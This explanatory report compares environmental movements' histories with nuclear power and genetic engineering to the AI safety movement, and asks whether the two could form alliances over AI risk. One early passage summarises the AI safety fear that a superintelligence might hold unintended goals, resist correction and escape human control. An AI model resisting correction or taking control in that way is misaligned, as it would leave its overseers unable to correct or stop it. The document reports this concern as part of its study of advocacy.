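# How environmental movements' past stances on technology shape their alliances over AI risk

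## Which movements are being compared?

Environmentalism is a movement of parties, charities, research bodies and local groups that try to protect nature, and the people who depend on it, from industrial harm. Its modern form took shape around 1970. Activists founded Friends of the Earth in 1969 and Greenpeace in 1971, and the first Green parties stood for election soon afterwards. Some of the movement's best-known campaigns have opposed technologies, including nuclear power from the 1970s and genetically modified (GM) crops from the 1990s. Most environmental groups also reject solar geoengineering, the cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere.

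The AI safety movement is younger and far smaller than the environmental movement. It consists of people and groups whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For years they mostly wrote papers and talked to officials, but since 2023 some have also marched in protest.

Both movements now face the same companies. AI firms train and run their systems in data centres, large buildings full of computers, and by late 2026 environmental groups were leading the campaign against these buildings. At least one of these groups, the American organisation Food & Water Watch, now also opposes the technology itself. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) sets out its case. This looks like the start of an alliance, but it is hard to say between whom, because people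 within each movement disagree.

### The environmental side

Green parties grew out of the ecology, peace and anti-nuclear movements. Because they stand in elections, they need positions on issues such as pensions and defence as well as the environment. When they win seats, they can vote on laws about AI, which campaign groups cannot do.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and similar campaigners are federations that rely on supporters' money and put pressure on governments and firms from outside. Sean Low, an environmental policy researcher at Wageningen University, interviewed staff at environmental non-governmental organisations (NGOs) about AI. Low's paper, *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (2026), describes the Friends of the Earth branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland as largely independent in its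 decisions, and Greenpeace International as a coordinating office. A statement from one branch therefore commits only that branch.

WWF, the World Resources Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists rely more on expertise, and some such groups work closely with companies and ministries. One of Low's interviewees, from an activist organisation that takes no government funding, contrasted it with WWF because of WWF's deep engagement with business and governments. The groups' publications on AI already reflect this difference. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped write a 2024 report on AI's threats to the climate. A year later, WWF's Swedish branch and AI Sweden, which is not an environmental body, wrote a primer on how AI could help food retailers and the wider economy become greener.

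Local residents' groups, by contrast, usually form around a site, and their members may have no opinion about AI beyond the data centre near them. In October 2026, 185 community, labour, climate and environmental justice organisations wrote to congressional leaders against a bill that would loosen environmental permitting. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), their complaints were about gas-fired power, water supplies and electricity bills, not extinction. The following month, Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported a similar demand from conservation groups, limited to public lands.

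Environmental organisations do not share a single position on AI. In nine interviews finished in 2025, Low found that the organisations he covered were either still discussing a formal position or did not want one, since some leave such matters to their branches. They also had few staff working on AI: one interviewee's branch, among the larger ones in its federation, had about 150 employees but only one or two part-time colleagues on AI. The first organisations to act on AI were mostly small hybrids, such as the Green Web Foundation and the Green Screen Coalition, which combine digital rights with climate work. Much has happened since, but a group that settled its view on AI within the last year or two may well change it again.

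### The AI safety side

The AI safety movement differs from others in its main fear, which is that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than today's chatbots. Developers train modern AI on enormous amounts of data instead of writing it line by line, and they can't tell just by inspecting the trained system what it will do in a new situation. If companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, its goals might differ from the ones its makers intended. It might then resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. The outcome could be human extinction, or a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important. Many advocates also worry about misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few hands.

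Technical researchers form the AI safety movement's oldest wing. They work in universities, government institutes and the companies building the most advanced systems. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and credits it with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, testing requirements in the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Security Institute. President Trump later rescinded the order. Some also suspect that safety staff lend respectability to companies that are speeding up regardless. Environmentalism has no close equivalent. WWF advises firms, but Greenpeace members seem unlikely to take jobs with a reactor builder to make its reactors safer.

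Policy groups take the argument to politicians and the public. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and it wrote the movement's two best-known open letters. ControlAI is smaller and blunter. Its staff of fewer than 15 meet legislators one at a time and tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone. ControlAI (2026) reported that they had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. Each briefing ends with a request for public support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) gives the organisation's own count of its supporters in Britain, 125 parliamentarians by early May. The supporters listed under ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include all four Green MPs elected at the 2024 general election (Siân Berry, Ellie Chowns, Carla Denyer and Adrian Ramsay), alongside Conservative peers and bishops.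 Signing takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of an alliance, but it does show that Green politicians will publicly endorse the extinction argument.

The comparison also covers protest organisations such as PauseAI, which started in 2023. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes told potential funders that it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent under $600,000 in its first three years. When they wrote, PauseAI had held the largest AI safety protest on record, with 300 people in London. On 21 November 2026, about a thousand people marched there for a pause, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and other groups hold their own protests. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the San Francisco leg of a nationwide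 American protest in October.

PauseAI sees itself as an organiser rather than a rebel group. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs citizens who share the concern, reformers inside institutions, rebels who force the issue, and "change agents" who organise everyone else. They class ControlAI as a reformer and PauseAI as a change agent. They describe the rebels as groups that draw on general hostility to AI, and PauseAI is wary of these groups. This wariness matters because data-centre opponents would be the obvious recruits for a mass movement.

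### What AI safety advocates ask for

The most modest demands are tests of new models for dangerous abilities, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before building or releasing their most powerful systems. The most drastic demands are a pause, a conditional ban on superintelligence, and a treaty to enforce the ban. Many researchers at AI companies support the tests but oppose a pause because they think careful development is the best way to learn how to control these systems.

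The demand for a pause reached the wider public on 22 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, outside auditors would check compliance, and legislators would set up new regulators. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories did not stop training.

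Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much less demanding statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no policy proposals and was meant to show that respectable people were worried about this risk.

The current demand comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported about 800 signatories at launch, and the institute later counted more than 134,000.

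The newer text is stricter than the 2023 letter in one way and looser in another. Its prohibition would last until both conditions are met, whereas the 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. But it applies only to a kind of system that the signatories expect in the future, not to existing AI, and the preamble welcomes AI tools that might bring health and prosperity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense"; he says it simply requires adequate safety measures. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that agreement on the aim gives people a reason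 to work out the details.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlines a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. The proposal draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Scher concedes that verification would be hard because benign and dangerous computing can look alike.

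An environmental group would find nothing about electricity, water or land in the 2025 statement, and a company could comply with it in full while continuing to build data centres.

### Shared words

Three ideas recur in environmental campaigns against technologies, and AI safety advocates use versions of all of them. One is the precautionary principle, the rule that people may guard against serious or irreversible harm before science has proven it. The 2025 statement takes a similar approach by putting the burden of proof on developers, though Greens and AI safety advocates may not mean the same thing by precaution.

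Corporate distrust is the view that firms profiting from a technology cannot be trusted to judge or control its risks. The 2023 letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who began in environmental policy, told Transformer that the lesson of climate campaigning was that "we shouldn't trust industry", and complained that some AI safety people still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys.

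Localism, the view that the people who live with a technology should be able to refuse it, is the hardest position to reconcile with AI safety. A town can turn down a data centre, but if the danger is extinction, it matters little where the computers are, so PauseAI wants a binding international treaty.

A coalition consists of separate organisations acting together for a shared aim, whether for one event or over years, so shared ideas alone are not enough. Longer commitments require much more agreement. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that Extinction Rebellion, the British climate protest group, and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026. For a joint march, two organisations need to agree on a date, a route and a few slogans. Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign network of 60 European NGOs, needs its members to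 keep agreeing on demands and tactics. A lasting alliance between environmental groups and AI safety advocates would have to survive offers that address only one side's concerns, such as a data centre powered entirely by renewables or a new model that has passed every safety test.

### A puzzle

On paper, the environmental and AI-risk movements look like natural allies. Each asks governments to halt a technology that its makers call progress, and critics answer both in the same way. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, an attack on AI restrictions, dismisses past alarm about nuclear energy and GM organisms as baseless "moral panics". *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* argues that exaggerated fear held back nuclear power, so the world burned more fossil fuel and millions died early from the polluted air, and that fear of AI could do similar damage.

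Many AI safety advocates tend to support nuclear power and GM crops, and to regard the campaigns against both as serious mistakes. A good number came to the subject as technology enthusiasts, some of them as transhumanists, who hope to improve the human body and mind by technical means. One commenter on the newsletter Roots of Progress wants serious safety engineering for AI, of the kind that kept the 1979 Three Mile Island accident from killing anyone. But the commenter doesn't want an agency that would treat AI as American nuclear regulators treated reactors, by reviewing and approving every design without weighing the benefits. Some AI safety advocates, however, want licences for advanced AI, which would also require review and approval.

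Their usual defence is that the cases differ in kind. A bad reactor or crop does limited damage, and people can learn from it and try again, whereas nobody gets a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. Many Greens would dispute that the damage is limited, since radioactive waste lasts for millennia and pollen spreads beyond the field where a crop is planted.

The precedents that AI safety groups choose show the same pattern. To show that societies can refuse a technology, the 2023 letter listed human cloning, altering genes that people pass to their children, eugenics and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. ControlAI looks to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The CFC treaty is the only environmental precedent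 among them. They do not include the halted reactors and banned crops that many Greens count as victories.

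## Why did environmental groups come to oppose nuclear power?

Most conservationists did not oppose nuclear power in the 1960s, and some preferred reactors to the dams that were flooding American valleys. Opposition formed over about fifteen years. It grew out of disputes over particular places and drew in peace campaigners whose main fear was nuclear war. This combination of groups makes the anti-nuclear movement the closest precedent for an alliance between environmentalists and people who fear a catastrophe from AI.

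### The bomb under Amchitka

In October 1969 the United States exploded a one-megaton nuclear bomb beneath Amchitka, a wildlife refuge in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, to prepare for a test about five times as large. Many people on the Pacific coast feared that the bigger bomb would cause earthquakes and a tsunami, and thousands of them disrupted traffic at the US-Canada border. In a chapter of Clapperton and Piper's *Environmental Activism on the Ground*, the historian Frank Zelko traces Greenpeace to one of these protests. Irving Stowe and Jim Bohlen, two older Americans living in Vancouver, met student radicals there and later formed the Don't Make a Wave Committee with them. According to Greenpeace's *Our founders*, the people around them included Quakers and other pacifists, ecologists, hippies and journalists. Some belonged to the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, and disliked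 the way British Columbia treated its wilderness. When Stowe left one meeting with a V-sign and the word "peace", a social worker named Bill Darnell answered "Make it a green peace!" The committee gave the name to its boat.

By Greenpeace's own account, the boat left Vancouver on 15 September 1971 to sail into the test zone. President Nixon delayed the test, the US Coast Guard arrested the crew on a technicality in the port of Akutan, and the boat never reached Amchitka. The bomb went off on 6 November. But the crew included experienced journalists, and the failed voyage drew a great deal of publicity. Early in 1972 the group registered itself as the Greenpeace Foundation and turned to French bomb tests in the South Pacific.

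Zelko thinks that the peace and environmental movements had merely overlapped before Amchitka, and that the committee set out to unite them. The older peace campaigners wanted sober, scientific argument, while the younger activists brought the beliefs of the counterculture. Participants called this split "mechanics versus the mystics", and it lasted through the 1970s. The voyage went ahead despite the split because pacifists and wilderness lovers could both oppose a specific bomb test with a set date and location. Joining the voyage didn't commit anyone to a view about nuclear electricity.

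### The Sierra Club accepts a reactor

Californian conservationists first treated nuclear power as a land-use problem. Around 1960 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) planned a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. David Pesonen, a law student and part-time editor at the Sierra Club, led the opposition and produced a booklet criticising both the site and nuclear power itself. According to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, the club's board fought the plant strenuously, but only because it would spoil the scenery. The board declined to argue that reactors were unsafe. Pesonen left, formed a separate organisation and lost in the state supreme court. PG&E gave up in late 1964 anyway, after it emerged that the plant would sit over the San Andreas Fault.

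PG&E next bought land in the Nipomo Dunes, which the club wanted to preserve, and the club asked it to look elsewhere. The Sierra Club (1967) told its members that the company had worked closely with the club's president, William Siri, and had settled on Diablo Canyon, private ranch land farther up the coast. On 7 May 1966 the board backed the arrangement by nine votes to one. Few Californians had heard of the canyon, according to the environmental history *Diablo Canyon, California* (2000). The club existed to protect fine landscapes, so it had little reason to refuse a reactor in a place that hardly anyone visited.

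David Brower, the club's executive director, disagreed, partly because he worried about the safety of nuclear power in general. The quarrel ran until 1969. It split the national board and the regional chapter, and members voted on it several times, according to an opinion piece in New Times, a local weekly. The piece overstates when it claims that nobody worried about radiation then, since Pesonen had been criticising reactors for years. Brower resigned in 1969, after a fight that was also about his spending and authority, and founded Friends of the Earth. The Sierra Club turned against nuclear power in 1974, when its board called for a halt to new reactors.

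### Vintners and physicists at Wyhl

Wyhl is a village in the wine country of south-west Germany, near the French border. When the regional utility announced a reactor there, the vintners mainly feared that clouds of steam from the cooling towers would change the local climate and harm the grapes.

The left gave the protesters little help at first. Many on the left expected nuclear power to bring jobs, and in 1972 a Communist newsletter in nearby Freiburg dismissed them as doctors and big vintners out for profit. Milder (2016), in *From Wyhl to Wall Street*, explains that organisers overcame this charge by persuading neighbours that damage to the vineyards would hurt the whole district, which depended on wine. The authorities gave opponents a second grievance at a licensing hearing in July 1974, when officials prevented them from speaking. The opponents walked out, carried a coffin marked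 "Democracy" through the town and held a mock funeral outside the mayor's house.

On 18 February 1975 about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the building site and stopped the machines. They stayed for months, put up a meeting house and ran a community college in the woods, where between 30 and 400 people came to hear talks on nuclear physics, travel or local folklore. Scientists from Freiburg explained reactors to farmers. After police turned a water cannon on the site, the local chairman of the Christian Democrats, the conservative party that governed the state, resigned and joined the opposition to the reactor. The Freiburg Communists also changed their minds. The utility never built the reactor.

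Most visitors who hoped to copy the Wyhl occupation at home failed. In a shorter account for the Environment & Society Portal, Milder explains that the Wyhl occupiers had been campaigning for four years and had already practised by occupying the site of a lead works across the Rhine. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, attempted occupations turned into battles with police who had also learned from Wyhl.

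The Wyhl coalition held together because its members could disagree about the danger and still want the same result. A vintner who feared fog and a physicist who feared a meltdown would both be satisfied if nobody built the reactor. Groups worried about AI have no single building whose cancellation would satisfy them all.

The wider movement soon gained a political party. *Thinking Globally, Acting (Trans-)Locally* (2010) opens with Petra Kelly, later a founder of the German Greens, telling a London rally against the Windscale reprocessing plant in April 1978 that she brought greetings from anti-nuclear movements in Europe, Australia and Japan. Feminists and human rights activists also helped to found the party in 1980, according to DW's *Germany's Green party*. Its members linked reactors and bombs directly. In a draft preamble to their programme, in German History in Documents and Images'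 *The Green Party Program at the Federal Level* (1981), they accused the established parties of forcing a choice "between Harrisburg or Hiroshima", referring to the Pennsylvania city near the Three Mile Island reactor. The Greens entered the West German parliament in 1983.

### Lovins's objection to big energy

Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, gave the movement a case against nuclear power that did not depend on the risk of accidents. In "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1976, Lovins contrasted two futures. On the "hard path", a country keeps building large, centralised plants, mostly to make more electricity. On the "soft path", it wastes less energy and turns to renewable sources that suit each job in scale and energy quality.

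Lovins argued that most people want warm rooms, hot water and movement, not electricity as such. He estimated that only about 8 per cent of American energy use needed electricity for anything other than low-temperature heating and cooling. A power station burns fuel at very high temperatures, loses about two-thirds of the energy as waste heat, and sends the rest down long wires, often to warm a house by a few degrees. Insulation or a solar panel could do that more cheaply.

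Lovins also objected to nuclear power on political grounds. Large plants need large amounts of capital, remote managers, specialist staff and, for nuclear fuel, armed guards. Lovins thought such a system would take decisions away from the people who lived with it, so nuclear power would be a mistake even if it were clean, safe and cheap. He also thought the two energy paths would compete for the same money and political attention, so a country couldn't simply follow both. An environmentalist who reasoned the same way about AI would object to who owned a superintelligence, even if the owners had proved they could control it.

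A weakness of Lovins's plan was that it relied on cleaner ways of burning coal until renewables were ready.

### How the news presented reactors

In "Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power" (1989), the American sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how these ideas fared in public. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 until after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They sorted the material into "packages", each with its own central idea about what was at stake, instead of counting stories for and against.

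| Frame | How it presents nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Progress | A step in technical and economic development |
| Energy independence | Protection against foreign oil suppliers |
| Public accountability | A business that hides dangers and escapes public control |
| Not cost-effective | A bad investment |
| Soft paths | The wrong kind of technology for a decent society |
| Runaway | A force that people released and can no longer control |
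| Devil's bargain | Real benefits now, with a terrible price to come |

For two decades, the frame of nuclear power as progress had almost no competition. When a reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966, the press paid little attention because no other frame in circulation would have made the accident look like a sign of a larger problem. By the late 1970s, there were several competing frames.

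Gamson and Modigliani used this history to explain some puzzling poll results. Support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, and it partly recovered once the burst of coverage after the accident had died down. People were also much readier to accept reactors in general than one in their own community. Because they treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems, their study can't show that the coverage caused the changes. Their list of frames does show how different the objections were. The runaway frame is close to what AI safety advocates believe, while the public accountability frame resembles what Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth usually argue about companies. One person could easily hold both views about nuclear power.

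### Two accidents

On 28 March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Protest in the Harrisburg area rose sharply afterwards, but local groups already existed. Chernobyl is a better test of whether accidents create movements, because its fallout reached many countries within days.

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the anti-nuclear protests that one national newspaper in each of four countries reported between 1975 and 1989. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany and rose modestly in Switzerland. France had slightly more protests but no more participants, and in the Netherlands nothing changed. Measured radiation can't explain these differences. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities banned children from playing on the grass, while across the bridge in Strasbourg the French authorities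 declared lettuces like those in Kehl harmless.

Koopmans and Duyvendak's explanation is political. West German activists were already fighting a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria that would reprocess used fuel, and 80,000 people had demonstrated against it less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats, then in opposition nationally, supported them. The French movement had withered after the Socialists took office in 1981. The Dutch government quickly postponed a decision on two new reactors, which left opponents with nothing to protest against, and a few dozen people came to the Dutch rallies.

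American coverage of Chernobyl rarely mentioned that the US nuclear industry had a better safety record, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, so the accident reinforced framings that were already hostile to nuclear power. Accidents therefore mostly help movements that already exist, which gives AI safety advocates reason to doubt that a disaster would win the public over.

### Why activists won in some countries

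*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements made similar demands at about the same time and drew on similar kinds of people, so these factors could not explain why their results differed. Kitschelt looked instead at how easily outsiders could influence each state's decisions and how well the state could carry them out.

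Sweden and the United States had relatively open political systems, and activists there lobbied, went to hearings and used elections. France and West Germany had closed systems, which pushed activists towards site occupations and confrontations with police. The French state was also strong enough to go ahead despite the protests. The West German and American governments were weaker because power was divided among courts, agencies and regional authorities, so opponents could delay projects until they became unattractive. Kitschelt noted that no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor licence. Sweden, whose state was both open and strong, adopted part of the movement's programme as official policy. Where protesters could neither get the state to listen nor change its policy, they put pressure on the political system itself, and one result in West Germany was a new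 party.

Four countries are a small sample, and *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of three of them, finds the idea too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics in the conflicts. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extends the comparison to 18 industrial countries in the period before Chernobyl. Political institutions mattered there too, but so did public opinion, divisions within the elite and whether the movement's goal was achievable, and the importance of each varied with the goal. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* adds that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change policy. For AI, this work suggests that environmental groups may easily delay data centres in a country where people who want a treaty cannot influence the government, since delay needs only one sympathetic court or council.

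### What the German closures cost

When a reactor closes, other power stations have to supply the electricity it produced. Many AI safety advocates therefore accuse the anti-nuclear movement of prolonging the use of coal. The German phase-out is the best-studied case. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close every reactor. Angela Merkel's centre-right government later extended the reactors' lives, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, when an estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany. It immediately closed eight of the seventeen reactors and planned to close the rest by 2022.

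Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of how individual power stations responded to demand, weather and fuel prices, then used it to calculate how much each station would have produced up to 2017 if the closed reactors had kept running at about 80 per cent of capacity. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions were 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the closures.

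One study put the net cost of Germany's nuclear closures at $12.2 billion a year. By far the largest part was $8.7 billion for about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Carbon emissions added $1.8 billion and higher running costs $1.6 billion, while lower accident risk and less waste saved only $0.2 billion. The closures have a net cost in all of the study's estimates, but the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. It falls to $6.4 billion if that value is $3 million instead of $7.9 million, and to $10.4 billion if the closures also led Germany to build more wind and solar power. A revised version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

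To test whether a very cautious government could have justified Germany's nuclear phase-out, Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident on the scale of Fukushima would have to be for the benefits to match the costs. They assumed that the closures brought forward the end of nuclear power by ten years and that such an accident would cost $750 billion, the top of the range of estimates for Fukushima. On those assumptions, the chance of one in Germany between 2011 and 2032 would have to be about one in three. Estimates for the world's reactors, scaled to Germany's share of them, suggest a chance of about 1 per cent or less. Yet 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

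### The Greens' reply

Greens answer that this accounting leaves out or undervalues their main worries, which are waste and accidents. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted, and Germany still has no permanent place to put it. In 2020 the federal waste company ruled out the salt dome at Gorleben after more than forty years of argument. Accidents are rare, but the company that causes one cannot pay for it, as at Fukushima, where most of the bill falls on Japanese society.

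Environmental groups also say that new reactors are a slow and expensive way to cut emissions. The French reactor at Flamanville was due in 2012 at a cost of €3.3 billion. It started supplying the grid in December 2024, by which time its owner, EDF, put the cost at €13.2 billion before financing. Wind and solar power have become much cheaper over the same period. The German government that agreed to phase out nuclear power in 2000 also passed a law guaranteeing renewable producers a good price. Renewables grew from about 6 per cent of German electricity use in 2000 to more than half in 2023.

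Cost is a strong argument against building reactors but a weak one for closing working reactors, whose construction costs are already sunk. The waste argument is similarly limited, because Germany needs a repository for the fuel it has already used whether or not it uses more. The renewables argument is harder to settle. Greens can fairly say that the phase-out and the growth of wind and solar were one political bargain, while critics can reply that a country with both nuclear power and renewables would have closed its coal plants sooner.

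### Changing positions

Energy shortages have led some Green parties to accept keeping reactors open longer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Belgium's governing coalition, which included two Green parties, agreed to keep two reactors open for another ten years. In Germany, the Green economy minister, Robert Habeck, brought coal plants back from reserve to save gas, and the government postponed the closure of the last three reactors from 31 December 2022 to 15 April 2023. The German Greens accepted the delay without changing their position on nuclear power, and in the 2025 election campaign they opposed the conservatives' proposal to examine a restart.

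The Finnish Greens went much further. They had left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 over permits for new reactors, but at their May 2022 party conference they endorsed nuclear power as sustainable energy. They also supported longer lives for existing reactors and asked for simpler licensing of small modular ones, which factories would build in sections. Conditions in Finland favoured the change. The country was already digging a permanent repository for used fuel, its dark winters limited solar power, and the war in Ukraine had made dependence on Russian energy look reckless. The party's younger members had also grown up with climate change, not Chernobyl, as their main fear, so they could support nuclear power without giving up their reasons for being Green.

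Few other groups have followed. The Green Party of England and Wales opposes new reactors, although a members' group called Greens for Nuclear Energy wants to change that. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth remain opposed, and in 2023 Greenpeace took the European Commission to court for classing some nuclear investments as green. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised reactor safety, has since 2018 supported temporary help for existing reactors that meet safety standards, if they would otherwise be replaced by gas. Diablo Canyon has divided campaigners again. Friends of the Earth helped negotiate its closure in 2016. California's legislature voted in 2022 to keep it open until 2030, and Friends of the Earth sued the following year.

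Public debate about nuclear power has shifted faster than environmental groups' positions. Ainsworth (2026), in a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, traces how people came to speak of nuclear energy less as a catastrophic risk and more as a necessity for cutting carbon emissions. Technology companies now want reactors to power their data centres, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

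## Why did they fight genetically modified crops harder than genetically engineered medicines?

By the late 1970s most environmental groups opposed nuclear power as such, though they left radiotherapy alone. Similarly, from the mid-1990s campaigners kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields, while diabetics switched to engineered insulin with hardly any protest. Both products depend on putting a gene from one organism into another. Campaigners treated them differently because of where the organisms went, who gained from them and who owned them. People now ask the same questions about AI.

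### Scientists set their own limits

Biologists were the first to raise concerns about genetic engineering. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms.

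That pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, were to be postponed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976.

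Asilomar became the standard example of scientists restraining themselves, and AI safety advocates have used it too. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same centre in 2017 that produced 23 principles for AI. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that the people who wrote the rules also wanted to do the experiments, and that the organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

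### A city council questions Harvard

Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for riskier genetic engineering work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. He told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists, according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a transcript of a film of the hearings. Vellucci had been talking about Frankenstein all week. Some people took that as a joke, but he insisted that it described what happens when scientists put genes together in a new way, according to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

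At a second hearing on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments in the NIH's two highest containment classes. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account from the time by a group of radical scientists, reports that the council also set up a board to examine the question. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council then voted unanimously to allow the work, with even Vellucci in favor. According to the National Library of Medicine, the additions to the rules included seats for laboratory technicians on the safety committees and mandatory safety training for workers.

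Localism led to conditional approval in Cambridge, where residents with the power to refuse considered the matter for half a year. Companies also liked the clear rules. Biogen, one of the first genetic engineering firms, opened there in 1982, and the city now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world.

National environmental groups went to the federal government instead. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers who took its money, so a drug company could ignore them. In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund (1976) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, American groups that work mainly through law and science, petitioned the health secretary about regulating the whole field. Friends of the Earth sued the following year, arguing that the government had issued the guidelines without first completing the environmental impact statement that American law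 requires for major federal actions. The draft statement had come out about three months after the guidelines, and the final version was finished only in late 1977. In a separate case, *Mack v. Califano* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978), a judge refused to stop experiments that the plaintiff said could release mutant bacteria. By then tests had suggested that the weakened bacteria were as feeble as their designers had hoped. The NIH began to relax its rules, and most environmental groups moved on.

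### Bacteria against frost

The 1976 guidelines had ruled out deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Two years later the NIH amended them to allow exceptions, and one of the first went to Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Frost damage to many crops starts with a common bacterium on the leaves. A protein on its surface acts as a template for ice crystals, so ice forms a few degrees below freezing instead of at much lower temperatures. Lindow deleted the gene for that protein and planned to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on young potato plants, where they would leave little room for the ordinary kind.

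Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who ran a small organisation called the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued in 1983, claiming that the NIH had skipped a required environmental study. The case was a procedural challenge, as the judge described it in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), so Rifkin did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. On 16 May 1984 the judge agreed with Rifkin. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the court held that the NIH had changed its rules, begun approving releases one by one and approved the Berkeley test, all without the required study. An appeals court confirmed in February 1985 that the NIH had not assessed the test adequately, but it lifted the judge's wider ban on approving other releases.

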